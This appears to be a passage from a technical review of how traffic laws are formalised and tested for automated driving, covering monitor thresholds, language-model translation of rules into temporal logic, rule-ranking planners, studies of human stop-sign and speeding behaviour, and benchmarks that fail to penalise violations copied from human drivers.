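One article of the traffic code forbids turning drivers from interfering with traffic going straight on. A turn counted as interference if the oncoming car then braked harder than 0.7 metres per second squared, and as unsafe if that car was too close to stop safely. The resulting threshold was a minimum of 3.4 seconds between the times at which the two cars would reach the point where their paths cross. In 341 recorded turns, this threshold wrongly flagged 9 and missed 42.

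Yu and colleagues preferred missing violations to accusing lawful drivers, because the monitor was meant for enforcement. But their threshold for cutting in ahead of another car produced 160 false alarms and only 8 misses, so false alarms probably account for part of the 19% violation rate they report for this rule.

When they applied the monitor to every vehicle in the recordings, the highest violation rates came from the most precise rules:

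| Rule | Threshold | Vehicles in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, including minimum speeds | set by law or signs | 95% |
| Following distance | set by law | 84% |
| Driving on a lane line | derived from drivers | 4% |
| Right of way when turning | derived from drivers | 1.85% |

The roads were congested, so most vehicles could meet neither the minimum speed of 100 km/h for the left lane of a two-lane carriageway nor the legal minimum gap of 50 metres. One car was doing 55.5 km/h less than 20 metres behind the next. The high violation rates therefore do not show that nearly all Chinese drivers speed on motorways. The low rates are equally hard to interpret, because a limit that 99% of lane changes meet classes few of them as violations. A threshold taken from common behaviour cannot reveal that the behaviour is unlawful. Measuring whether another driver had to brake avoids some of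 this circularity, because it depends on the effect of a manoeuvre and not on how common it is.

### Letting a language model translate

Writing these formulas by hand takes people who know both traffic law and logic, so Manas and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. Their system, TR2MTL, instructs a model to translate a traffic rule into MTL and gives it a list of the permitted operators and two worked examples. In one version, the examples include intermediate reasoning that breaks the rule into parts and translates each part before combining them. A person is supposed to check and edit the result.

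The dataset contains 50 rules compiled from German law, the Vienna Convention and earlier research. GPT-4 translated 72.91% of them correctly with step-by-step examples and 43.75% without. GPT-3.5 reached 66.66% and 39.58%. GPT-4's percentages match 35 and 21 correct translations out of 48, presumably because two of the 50 rules served as examples. With so few rules, a handful of different answers would change the result noticeably. The step-by-step examples helped in this test, but the GPT-4 version dates from March 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

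All of GPT-4's wrong translations were valid MTL, so a grammar checker would have accepted them. Most of the errors were in the logical connectives. One of the rules applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", and the formula has to use "or" in place of that "and". If a model writes "and", the rule applies only to a car that is at a roundabout and a crossroads at once. A monitor using that formula would never report a violation, and the lack of reports could be mistaken for good driving.

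Manas and colleagues also removed some of the legal difficulty before giving the text to the models. German law requires drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle. The dataset replaces such phrases with more concrete ones, such as a speed below a maximum limit. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the models translate rules after a person has decided what the vague words mean.

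### Vague terms, exceptions and conflicts

Some legal terms, such as California's "reasonable and prudent" following distance, don't specify a number. Better translation can't supply one, and the possible sources give different answers. Court decisions have legal authority but cover only the disputes that reached a court. For the "substantially higher speed" that German law requires for overtaking, Esterle and colleagues found a ruling that set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and applied it to cars for lack of anything better. Physical models of braking give a distance for every situation, but Yu and colleagues found that most of the lane changes they examined left less distance than one such model requires. Taking the number from drivers brings back the circularity of judging their behavior by a standard derived from it.

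Researchers sometimes loosen even clear rules when they formalize them. McLachlan and colleagues, whose work the survey by Manas and colleagues describes, allow a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match how the police enforce them, which permits another 3.25 mph where the limit is 65 mph. The statute isn't vague here, so a developer who adopts the tolerance is choosing to depart from it.

Exceptions are manageable when the law lists them, as with passing on the right, but many are less definite. The survey's example is a ban on crossing a solid line, except to get past a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". A programmer can add the exception to the formula, but must then define "caution". The program also has to determine whether the vehicle ahead has stalled or is waiting at a red light. No list can cover every combination of circumstances, and a missing exception can leave the car stuck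 or make a lawful manoeuvre look like a violation.

Two rules can also conflict. Esterle and colleagues found a case in the German regulations, which give traffic on the main carriageway the right of way but also require cars to take turns where a lane ends (a zipper merge). The regulations do not make the second rule an exception to the first. Courts often divide the blame when a zipper merge ends in a crash, which gives a planner no basis for deciding which car should go first.

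### A delivery van beside a solid line

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a car's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from oncoming traffic. The car can wait behind the van or cross the line to pass it.

Censi and colleagues proposed handling such cases with a rulebook, which ranks rules by importance so that the car breaks a less important rule to keep a more important one. Manas and colleagues describe the ranking as placing ethical duties, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law and local conventions below it. A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules.

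Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, require a complete ranking instead. Their planner compares paths on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if there is a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. They illustrate it with five paths past a broken-down vehicle, and the same numbers serve for the van. A higher cost means a worse violation:

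| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score, progress above lane | Score, lane above progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the van and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| Pass without returning, with a larger lane violation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| Stay in the lane behind the van | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Stay in the lane and hit the van | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 | 36 |

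One possible rulebook ranks avoiding collisions highest but does not rank progress against staying in the lane. It rules out colliding. It also rules out the two paths that pass without returning to the lane, because passing and then returning makes equal progress and is better on the lane rule. The remaining options are to wait or to pass and then return. Each is better on one of the two unranked rules, so the rulebook ranks neither option above the other.

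Halder and colleagues rank collisions first, progress second and the lane third. The score in the fourth numerical column is 32 times the collision cost, plus 4 times the progress cost, plus the lane cost. These multipliers preserve the ranking because the lane cost is at most 3, less than the 4 points for one step of progress, and the weighted progress and lane costs total at most 27, less than the 32 points for one collision. The lowest score is 5, so the car crosses the line, passes the van and returns.

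The last column swaps the priority of progress and lane, with multipliers of 32 for collision, 8 for lane and 1 for progress. The road, the van and the candidate paths are the same, but staying behind the van now has the lowest score, so the car waits for as long as the van is there.

An oncoming car can also change the planner's choice under the original ranking. If all three passing paths would now hit that car, each gains 32 points, and waiting has the lowest total, at 20. The planner recalculates during the drive, so the car could wait for the oncoming car to go by and then pass.

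The costs in the table are whole numbers because the planner sorts violations into bands. Without the bands, even a tiny difference in progress would determine the choice of path before the planner considered the lane. The car would then choose the path with the largest lane violation, which gets slightly farther ahead than the others, and stay on the wrong side of the line. Halder and colleagues also had to measure both how far and how long a path crosses the line, because two of the passing paths go equally far over but only one returns. Traffic codes also don't specify the width of the bands or the balance between distance and time.

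For more realistic tests, Halder and colleagues ranked twelve rules. Avoiding collisions is second, making way for an ambulance third, staying in the lane sixth and keeping to the schedule last. At one simulated junction, the car left its lane to let an ambulance through and then returned. The rule about keeping traffic moving doesn't apply when a slow vehicle is ahead in the same lane, so a car waiting behind the van would break only the schedule rule. Read literally, the twelve rules therefore make the car wait, although it passes the van in the three-rule example.

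Across 1,750 simulated scenarios, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average to find a path. Optimising one rule after another took 4.9 seconds and found no workable path in 51.3% of the scenarios. The simulated car needed a new plan every 0.2 seconds, so on the workstation used, the planner was too slow to drive a real car this way. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested it on a road.

### What strict adherence can mean

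The van creates a legal conflict only if the car has a legal duty to make progress. If arriving on time is just a preference, a car that follows the code strictly can wait, even if that annoys its passengers and the drivers behind. German law forbids driving so slowly as to impede traffic "without good reason", and a blocked lane is arguably a good reason. The regulations also forbid stopping on a motorway. Read literally, that ban and a ban on crossing the line would leave a car behind a breakdown with no lawful option. There may also be no conflict if the law lets drivers cross the line to get around an obstruction.

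A car can adhere strictly to the traffic code by taking a lawful path whenever one exists. In the framework that Halder and colleagues describe, the planner that allows violations runs only after other software has failed to find a path that satisfies every rule. They also recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve each deliberate violation, and that the car carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is refused.

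When no lawful path exists, strict adherence can only mean breaking the lowest-ranked rules by the smallest amount. An inspector who had the formulas, thresholds and ranking could check whether a car did this. But the traffic code doesn't supply the whole ranking, so the developer has to fill in the rest. If a car crosses the line because its ranking puts progress above staying in its lane, that is a design choice the developer can reverse by swapping two entries in the ranking. A car that crosses because drivers in its training data did so may take the same path around the van, but it has no ranking for the developer to edit.

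## How often human drivers break the rules, and whether it causes crashes

The share of drivers who stop fully at a stop sign varies widely between studies. In Qatar, Shaaban and colleagues (2017) found that 25% did, averaged across drivers who met crossing cars and those who didn't.

Cross traffic has a large effect on these rates. McKelvie observed drivers in Quebec between 1979 and 1985. Depending on the count, 59% to 78% of them stopped fully when there was traffic on the crossing road, compared with 12% to 33% when there was none. Cross traffic affected stopping more than the driver's age or sex did.

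Drivers also treat some signs as more necessary than others. Hendrick (2000) found that, when no cross traffic was present, 82% of drivers stopped at a stop sign that local people considered appropriate, compared with 37% at one they considered unnecessary.

The view from the stop line also affects where drivers slow down. Researchers used drones to film 62 vehicles at two junctions in Michigan, again with no cross traffic, and most drivers slowed down without stopping. At one sign, a raised lawn hid cars coming from the right, and the best view of the crossing road was about 30 feet past the sign. Drivers there reached their lowest speed an average of 29 feet past it. A driver who stops completely at that point has a reason to stop there, but still breaks a rule that requires a stop at the line.

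The choice of sites can also raise or lower the measured rate. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* covered 196 sites for 30 minutes each, including 37 stop signs, where nearly half of drivers treated the stop sign as a yield sign. The community had raised safety concerns about the sites, so the rate for all of Colorado may be lower. Bicycle Colorado campaigns for cyclists, and its partner, Obvio AI, works on automated traffic enforcement, so both have an interest in the result. Enforcement may change the rate too. Obvio reports that its cameras reduced stop-sign running in school zones in one Maryland county by nearly 70% in four months.

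Finally, the result depends on what counts as a stop. Observers who follow SFMTA's *Standard Operating Procedure Stop Sign Compliance* (2018), from San Francisco's transport agency, accept only a complete stop. The Federal Highway Administration's *Leveraging the Second Strategic Highway Research Program Naturalistic Driving Study* (2017) applies three different thresholds to the same recordings from rural Pennsylvania:

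| Place | Cross traffic | What counts as a stop | Drivers who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | absent | full stop | 12–33% |
| Quebec | present | full stop | 59–78% |
| Qatar | mixed | full stop | 25% |
| Rural Pennsylvania | mixed | 0 mph | 49.7% |
| Rural Pennsylvania | mixed | below 3 mph | 65.9% |
| Rural Pennsylvania | mixed | below 6 mph | 82.3% |

Drivers may also behave better when they know someone is studying them. In an on-road experiment by Bao and Boyle, 81% of drivers stopped completely, far more than in Pennsylvania. However, those drivers were approaching divided highways, where they may have had more reason to stop than on an ordinary country road.

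### Where rolling drivers look

The Pennsylvania recordings come from a naturalistic driving study with more than 3,100 volunteers, 31 of whom crossed four similar rural junctions a total of 411 times. Each time, the driver came from a minor road with a stop sign and met a main road with a speed limit above 50 mph. Instruments in the car recorded speed ten times a second, and staff at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute reviewed the video frame by frame to note where the driver was looking.

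One driver made 130 of the crossings in the sample, and six drivers made 79% of them, so the percentages depend heavily on the habits of a few people.

Drivers looked almost entirely straight ahead until they were about 98 feet from the centre of the junction. From there to the centre, they spent an average of 5.1 seconds looking along the crossing road. The researchers also compared scanning (looking left and right) before and after each driver reached their lowest speed. The scanning figure for the period before the lowest speed was 74.5% for drivers who rolled through and 39.2% for drivers who stopped completely.

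These percentages can be read in two ways. According to the abstract, rolling drivers spent 74.5% of their time before the stop scanning the junction. But the method section describes the percentages before and after the stop as "complementary". If they add up to 100%, 74.5% is the share of the driver's scanning that took place before the lowest speed. The second reading fits the other results better. Drivers spent 83% of their glance time looking forward until they were 197 feet away, so those who rolled can hardly have spent three-quarters of the whole approach looking sideways.

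On the second reading, the two groups scanned at different times, but the percentages don't show which group scanned for longer. Suppose a rolling driver scans for 2 seconds, 1.5 of them before the slowest point, and a driver who stops scans for 6 seconds, 2.4 of them before the stop. Their percentages are 75% and 40%, close to the real ones, yet the driver who stopped scanned for longer even before stopping.

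Waiting accounts for some but not all of the difference, because a driver who stops for crossing cars keeps watching them afterwards. With both crossing traffic and a queue, the figures were 66.0% for drivers who rolled through and 25.1% for those who stopped fully, a gap of 41 percentage points. With no traffic in sight, they were 79.6% and 55.0%, a gap of 25 points.

These results suggest that many drivers who roll through stop signs check the crossing road early so that they can keep moving. A policy trained to imitate them can learn to roll through slowly without learning to check first.

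The study does not show that an early check is as safe as a stop, because the researchers had no crash outcomes to compare. A driver who looks from farther back may have a worse view, as at the Michigan junction with the raised lawn. A driver who notices a pedestrian late while still moving also needs room to stop, whereas a stationary driver can stay put. At 5 mph, with a one-second reaction time and firm braking, a car travels nearly 9 feet before it stops, which may be enough to put it in the crosswalk.

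There are also doubts about the measurements. In 17.3% of crossings the driver wore sunglasses, so staff had to infer glance direction from head movements. In another 12.2% they noted problems such as sun glare or grainy video (some crossings may have had both). The statistical test for scanning treated every crossing as a separate observation, although 130 came from one person, so its very small p-values overstate how certain the difference is.

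Drivers' answers about their habits were a poor guide to their recorded behavior. Volunteers who said they never or rarely rolled through stop signs did so about as often as those who admitted to it. Those who rated rolling stops as highly risky were more likely to make them than those who saw a medium risk, at least under the 3 mph and 6 mph thresholds. The researchers suspect people gave the answers they thought a transport researcher wanted to hear.

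### Crashes and near-crashes at rural junctions

The Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Driver and the Roadway* (2024) draws on the same pool of volunteers but covers 199 rural junctions in six states. The researchers counted a minimum speed of about zero as a full stop, anything up to about 5 mph with clear braking as a rolling stop, and anything faster as no stop. By these definitions, drivers failed to stop in 243 of 1,073 passes (23%) at junctions where only the minor road had stop signs, and in 1,340 of 3,959 passes (34%) at all-way stops.

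These rates leave out ordinary rolling stops, which the researchers grouped with full stops in their statistical models. They may also include some lawful driving, because some approaches had a separate channel for right turns, where drivers may only have had to yield.

Other traffic again made a large difference. At all-way stops, the odds that a driver made a full or rolling stop were 7.6 times higher if a vehicle was present on another approach. (The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Drivers who had exceeded the speed limit by 10 mph or more on the approach had 1.85 times the odds of not stopping.

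To study risk directly, the researchers looked for crashes, near-crashes and other safety-critical events. They found only 19 on approaches with stop signs, and compared them with 111 ordinary passes, called baselines, at junctions where such events had occurred:

| Type of stop | Safety-critical events | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 21% | 25% |
| Rolling stop | 37% | 44% |
| No stop | 42% | 32% |

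The odds of not stopping were 1.65 times as high in the events as in the baselines. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 4.47, so the data are compatible with a fourfold increase in the odds, no increase or a decrease. This is weak evidence that failing to stop is dangerous, but it should not be taken as evidence that failing to stop is safe.

The table provides even less evidence about rolling stops, because its percentages correspond to only seven rolling stops and four full stops among the events. The baselines and the events both had about 1.76 rolling stops for every full stop, which would suggest that rolling below 5 mph was no riskier than stopping. But one or two more of either kind of stop among the events would change their ratio considerably.

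The way the researchers selected events could also have exaggerated the risk of not stopping. They kept only events in which the volunteer was at fault, and a driver who doesn't stop at a stop sign is more likely to be at fault in any event that follows.

People who don't stop may also differ from other drivers in ways that affect their crash risk. Nicole Oneyear, first author of the study's report, says in InTrans' *Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022) that people who take risks with their speed are also more likely to take them at stop signs. If such a driver crashes after rolling through a stop sign, the cause may be their approach speed or phone use. An automated car that copied only the rolling stop would not necessarily have the same risk.

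Police records contain many more crashes. In earlier research cited by the Federal Highway Administration, drivers who failed to stop accounted for 25% of right-angle crashes. Estimating the risk from that percentage also requires knowing how often drivers fail to stop without crashing. If they fail to stop on 23% of passes and in 25% of crashes, the failure adds very little risk, but it adds a great deal if they fail to stop on only 2% of passes. The 23% from the naturalistic study isn't a suitable comparison because it comes from different roads and uses a different definition.

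In Minnesota, drivers who chose too small a gap in the traffic accounted for 56% of right-angle crashes at rural junctions with stop signs on the minor road. A full stop gives the driver more time to judge the gap, but doesn't prevent this mistake by itself. Retting and colleagues (2003) found that crashes at stop signs were more likely to cause injuries when the driver had failed to stop. Stopping could therefore reduce the harm even if it changed the number of crashes only slightly.

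### Speed and following distance

Speeding was more common than missed stops on the rural approaches. In about 81% of passes at both kinds of junction, the driver exceeded the speed limit at some point in the last 600 metres before the stop sign. At all-way stops, 20% exceeded it by more than 10 mph. These figures use the highest speed in that stretch, so they include drivers who were over the limit only briefly.

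Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, measured how far drivers depart from a rule as well as how often. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 103,354 recordings of traffic in six American cities, each 20 seconds long. Once a second, a program gave each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for each of two rules:

distance score = min(1, gap / (3 × speed))

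speed score = min(1, speed limit / speed)

The gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and 3 × speed is how far the car would travel in three seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with 40 metres to the next vehicle has a distance score of 40/60, or 0.67. A car that follows the rule has a score of 1, however large the gap.

The program averaged each vehicle's scores over the T moments of a recording, then over the N vehicles in it, and finally over all S recordings:

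mean score = (1/S) Σ (1/N) Σ (1/T) Σ score

The result was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. More than half of the drivers kept the full distance, and drivers observed the speed limit more than 60% of the time. Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that drivers deviate from both rules, but further from the distance rule.

Bogdoll and colleagues based their distance score on the German rule that a driver must be able to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly, but they took the required gap from the American three-second recommendation. The score therefore measures compliance with advice. A driver two seconds behind the next car scores 0.67 but may be within California's "reasonable and prudent" rule. Any score of at least 0.6 would meet the German rule of thumb of 1.8 seconds. Hardly any scores were below 0.4, which corresponds to 1.2 seconds.

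The formula gives a score of 1 to drivers with nobody close ahead, so the share of drivers who keep their distance includes some who had no opportunity to follow too closely. Among drivers who had a vehicle in front of them, the share that kept three seconds must be lower than the overall figure.

Both results exclude slow vehicles, mainly to leave out parked cars and traffic jams. The distance score omits vehicles below 5 km/h, and the speed score omits those below 80% of the limit. This is reasonable for measuring what drivers do when they have a choice, since a car in a jam can't speed. But the 60% is not a share of all driving. Including the slow vehicles would raise the mean speed score, because they would all count as fully compliant.

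A speed score is also easy to misread. Bogdoll and colleagues score a speeding car by dividing the limit by its speed, so a score of 0.75 means the car is 33% over the limit, or going 40 mph where the limit is 30 mph. They found few scores below 0.75 and write that drivers therefore usually go no more than 25% over the limit, but a car going 25% over would score 0.8.

The mean of 0.967 can make speeding look smaller than it is. If 60% of the scores were exactly 1, the other 40% would average about 0.92, or roughly 9% over the limit. A policy that matched these drivers would then speed regularly, but usually not by much.

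### Whether it is safer to keep up with the traffic

Drivers often defend speeding by saying that a car keeping up with traffic is safer than one keeping to the limit. The usual source for this claim is David Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964), which compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed with speeds measured on the same American highways. The crash rate formed a U-shaped curve, lowest for drivers near the average speed or slightly above it and higher for those who were much slower or much faster.

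Overtaking is a plausible mechanism. Hauer (1971) showed that a car travelling at the median speed is involved in the fewest overtakings, counting both the cars it passes and the cars that pass it. If each overtaking carries some risk, a car slower than the median creates risk too.

However, Solomon took the speeds of the crashed cars from accident reports, which relied on estimates made after the event. White and Nelson pointed out in 1970 that errors in these estimates could produce a U-shaped curve by themselves. An invented example shows how. Suppose that 10% of drivers crash whatever their speed, and that one in ten crash reports puts the speed 10 mph too low and another one in ten puts it 10 mph too high:

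| Speed | Drivers on the road | Actual crashes | Crashes reported at this speed | Apparent crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 100 | 10 | 16 | 16% |
| 50 mph | 800 | 80 | 66 | 8.25% |
| 60 mph | 100 | 10 | 16 | 16% |

The remaining two crashes are reported at 30 mph and 70 mph. Slow and fast drivers then seem to crash about twice as often as average ones, even though everyone has the same risk, because most drivers are near the average and so more errors move crashes out of the middle group than into it.

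Some of the slow cars in Solomon's data were slowing to turn or had just pulled out of a side road, so their drivers had not chosen to cruise below the speed of traffic. West and Dunn (1971) found that the extra risk at low speeds shrank considerably when they removed turning vehicles.

Charles Lave revived the argument in 1985 with data from American states. Death rates were higher in states where speeds varied more, but had no clear relation to average speed. Lave concluded that variation in speed kills, not speed itself. Davis (2002) replied that a pattern among states need not hold for individual drivers. Suppose a driver's risk of death rises with the fourth power of speed. If half the drivers go at 40 mph and half at 60 mph, there are about 24% more deaths than if everyone drives at 50 mph, although the average speed is the same. Deaths rise with variation, as in Lave's account, but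 the drivers at 40 mph have less than half the risk of a driver at 50 mph and would endanger themselves by speeding up.

Kloeden and colleagues (1997) avoided several of these problems in *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement*. They reconstructed the speeds of cars in injury crashes in Adelaide, where the limit was 60 km/h, and compared them with the speeds of cars that passed the same places at similar times. They excluded turning cars. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above 60 km/h, and they found no significant increase in risk for slower cars. This is much better evidence for city streets than Solomon's curve, but it doesn't settle what happens on a motorway, where fast traffic approaches a slow car from behind.

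The evidence on severity is more consistent. In Nilsson's power model (2004), the number of fatal crashes on a road is proportional to the fourth power of the average speed, so a 5% increase in speed means about 22% more fatal crashes. Elvik (2009) found a similar exponent for rural roads but about 2.6 for urban roads, where the same increase in speed means about 14% more fatal crashes.

For a single car, the difference comes partly from stopping distance. A car at 30 mph stops in about 26 metres if its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Under the same assumptions, a car at 40 mph (a speed score of 0.75 where the limit is 30 mph) is still moving at about 32 mph after 26 metres. If a pedestrian is standing there, the first car just stops in time, but the second hits them. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft,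 2011) estimated that about one in four pedestrians struck at 32 mph die.

The case for matching drivers who speed is therefore weak on city streets. It is stronger on a motorway with no pedestrians, where traffic may be moving at 75 mph in a 65 mph limit. A car that keeps to 65 mph will probably be overtaken more often, and drivers may misjudge how quickly they are closing on it. But a car at 75 mph has a third more kinetic energy than one at 65 mph, so any crash is likely to be worse.

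The comparison between keeping to the speed limit and matching the flow of traffic also depends on how many cars keep to the limit. A single car at the limit among faster traffic makes speeds more varied and barely changes the average. If a large share of cars kept to the limit, the average would fall and the remaining fast drivers would be the outliers. A fleet trained to match the flow would instead help keep the average where human drivers had set it.

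## Simulation and benchmark tests of learned drivers against traffic rules

Several common test scores don't count rolling stops and speeding as errors, so they can't show whether a policy has copied these habits from human drivers.

The simplest score is the distance between the policy's planned path and the path the human drove. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of that distance over all the planned points, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one. In this invented example, a car is 6.5 metres short of a stop line and moving at 5 metres per second. The human rolls across the line at 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph. The columns show how far the car has travelled after each second:

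| Path | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's recording | 4 m | 7 m | 10 m | 13 m | – | – |
| Plan that stops before the line, then sets off | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m | 7 m | 2.75 m | 6 m |
| Plan that crosses the line at 9 mph | 5 m | 9 m | 13 m | 17 m | 2.5 m | 4 m |

The lawful plan has the larger error on both measures, although the other plan crosses the line even faster than the human did. A plan that copied the human exactly would have no error, whether the human made a rolling stop or a full one. Displacement error therefore detects a missing stop only where the human driver stopped.

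Some simulators directly score compliance with traffic rules. The public leaderboard for CARLA, the simulator Kieto used, multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty for infractions such as running a red light. The score does not use human recordings, so it penalizes a violation copied from human drivers as much as any other.

### When the human broke the rule too

NAVSIM is a public benchmark built on recordings of real driving. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe its second version in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. It adds artificial camera views from positions near the recorded route, which show how a policy copes after a small deviation without the expense of a full closed-loop simulation. Its extended score, EPDMS, combines nine sub-scores:

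EPDMS = Π fₘ × (Σ wₘ fₘ / Σ wₘ)

The product covers four sub-scores: collisions for which the car is at fault, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and obeying traffic lights. A zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. The second factor is a weighted average of five others: time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. Each fₘ depends on the human's driving as well as the policy's:

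fₘ = 1 if the human's sub-score m is 0; otherwise fₘ = the policy's sub-score m

At a red light, if all the other sub-scores are perfect, the formula gives these results:

| Human | Policy | fₘ for traffic lights | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 1 | 1 |
| Stops | Runs the light | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the light | Runs the light | 1 | 1 |
| Runs the light | Stops | 1 | 1 |

A policy scores zero if it runs a red light that the human driver obeyed. If the human also ran the light, the policy is not penalized for running it and earns no extra credit for stopping. The score therefore detects learning failures at traffic lights but misses violations copied from human drivers.

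The filter keeps a policy from scoring zero for a sensible manoeuvre that the human driver also made, such as driving on the wrong side of the road to pass a stopped delivery van. It also helps when the map or traffic-light label is wrong, since the human's apparent violation is then a sign of the error. But the formula can't distinguish these cases from a driver who ran the light. A developer could compute the score with and without the filter and look at the scenes where the two differ. This would still miss rolling stops and speeding, because none of the nine sub-scores covers stop signs or speed limits.

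Sudhakar and colleagues' red-light measure has the same limitation, because it leaves out cases where the human ran the light. They tried two changes to how a VLA model is trained. The first gives more weight to recordings in which the driver brakes or pulls away. A recording qualifies if, for example, the driver brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared at any moment, or slows by more than 30% within the next five seconds. The weights are then rescaled to average 1, so that the change doesn't act as a higher learning rate. The second adds three slots to the language model's input sequence and trains the network to encode the light's colour and the stop line's position in them. The labels come from perception software that already runs in the car.

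| Training | Crosses the line at red | Stops at green | Speed error at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s |
| Extra slots | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s |
| Extra slots and new weights | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s |

A "stop at green" means that the planned speed falls below 1 metre per second where the human drove on. The improvement at red lights is only half a percentage point, and false stops at green rose by slightly more. Sudhakar and colleagues give no margins of error and do not report these measures for the new weights alone. Displacement error, the average distance from the human's path, fell by about 10% both at traffic lights and elsewhere. A test using only that measure would have shown a clear success and missed the extra stops at green.

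The new weights could even make the network more likely to copy violations. A driver who slows from 30 mph to 5 mph and rolls through a stop sign meets the 30% criterion, just like a driver who stops, so both recordings get more weight in training. The extra slots help the network locate the stop line, but it is still trained to copy whatever the driver did there.

### Rewards for keeping the rules

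Developers need a training signal besides the demonstrations to teach a policy to follow a rule that its demonstrators broke. Reinforcement learning can provide one.

*Imitation Is Not Enough*, by Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo (2022), made an influential case for adding explicit penalties to imitation. The team trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, rewarding similarity to the human drivers and penalising collisions and leaving the road. They then grouped simulated test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Pure imitation did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

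These failures were collisions and departures from the road, which the recorded drivers seldom had, so the result concerns failures of learning. The reward did not cover stop signs or speed limits, so neither part of the objective would have penalized a policy that rolled through an empty junction as the drivers did.

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, put traffic rules into the reward. They started with a small language model that accepts images and trained it by imitation on about 20,000 images from CARLA. It imitated a program that followed a planned route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. No human driving was involved, so the study can't show whether such rewards remove human habits.

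The second stage of training uses three rules adapted from the UK Highway Code: safe speed, safe following distance, and priority for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Much of this is advice and not binding law. For each image, the program draws four candidate actions close to the policy's own prediction. It projects the car's motion a short time ahead under each action and checks the applicable rules. Each candidate then receives this reward:

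reward = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules kept − squared distance from the demonstrator's action

A candidate scores +1 for each rule it keeps and −1 for each rule it breaks. The program then makes candidates with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the speed and priority rules both apply, and the demonstrator drove on when it should have yielded. A candidate that copies the demonstrator keeps the speed rule but breaks the priority rule, for a reward of 0 + 0.025 − 0 = 0.025. A second candidate reduces the throttle by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and keeps both rules, for a reward of 1 + 0.05 − 0.16 = 0.89. The penalty for departing from the demonstrator is much smaller than the gain from keeping the priority rule, so this reward could in principle train a policy to stop copying the violation.

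Dagda and colleagues tested the policies on about 3,600 other images. Their compliance scores, converted here into pass rates, show how the best of three training methods compared with imitation alone:

| Check | Imitation alone | With rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 96.0% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| Yielding to pedestrians and cyclists | 0% | 100% |
| All checks together | 92.9% | 97.6% |

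The imitation policy passed 92.9% of checks overall but failed every yielding check. If the overall figure pools all the checks, yielding made up at most 7.1% of them. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the car mostly obeyed traffic rules and missed its failure to yield.

A failure to yield here means the car did not begin to slow down when somebody had priority, such as a pedestrian waiting to cross a side road the car was turning into. The car would not necessarily have hit them.

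The reason the imitation policy failed is less clear. Dagda and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning when to slow down as a precaution, but they do not report how often the demonstrator slowed for pedestrians. If it seldom did, the policy was copying a violation. The policy also imitated the demonstrator poorly, with throttle predictions that differed from the demonstrator's by an average of 47% of the full range. The difference fell to 19% after the second stage, because the reward also penalised departures from the demonstrator. Some of the improvement in rule-keeping may therefore come from better imitation. Dagda and colleagues do not test a version with the same extra training but no rule rewards, which would have separated the two effects.

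They retrained the policy with one rule at a time left out of the reward. Without the yielding rule, the policy broke that rule 6.1% of the time. If this is a share of the images in which somebody had priority, the policy learned nearly all of its yielding from the other two rules and the demonstrator. But the percentages may refer to all the test images, which would explain why the policy trained on all three rules broke the following-distance rule 5.9% of the time, while its compliance score implies violations in about 10% of the images where that rule applied. In that case, 6.1% could be most of the images that required yielding, and the yielding reward would have been essential.

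In one result that may reflect copied violations, the imitation policy met the safe-speed rule only 43.6% of the time on roads classed as icy, and rule rewards raised this to 100%. Dagda and colleagues attribute the low figure to demonstrations that did not always comply with the rules. However, the demonstrator drove in clear and rainy weather, and a vision-language model classified the road surface from the images. The model may have mistaken some wet roads for icy ones, in which case the demonstrator's speed may have been reasonable.

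The same checker produced both the training reward and the final score. If its vision model fails to detect a pedestrian at the kerb, the policy receives no penalty for driving on, either in training or in the test. The 100% in the table therefore means only that the checker found no violations, and the policy may still have failed to yield in cases the checker missed.

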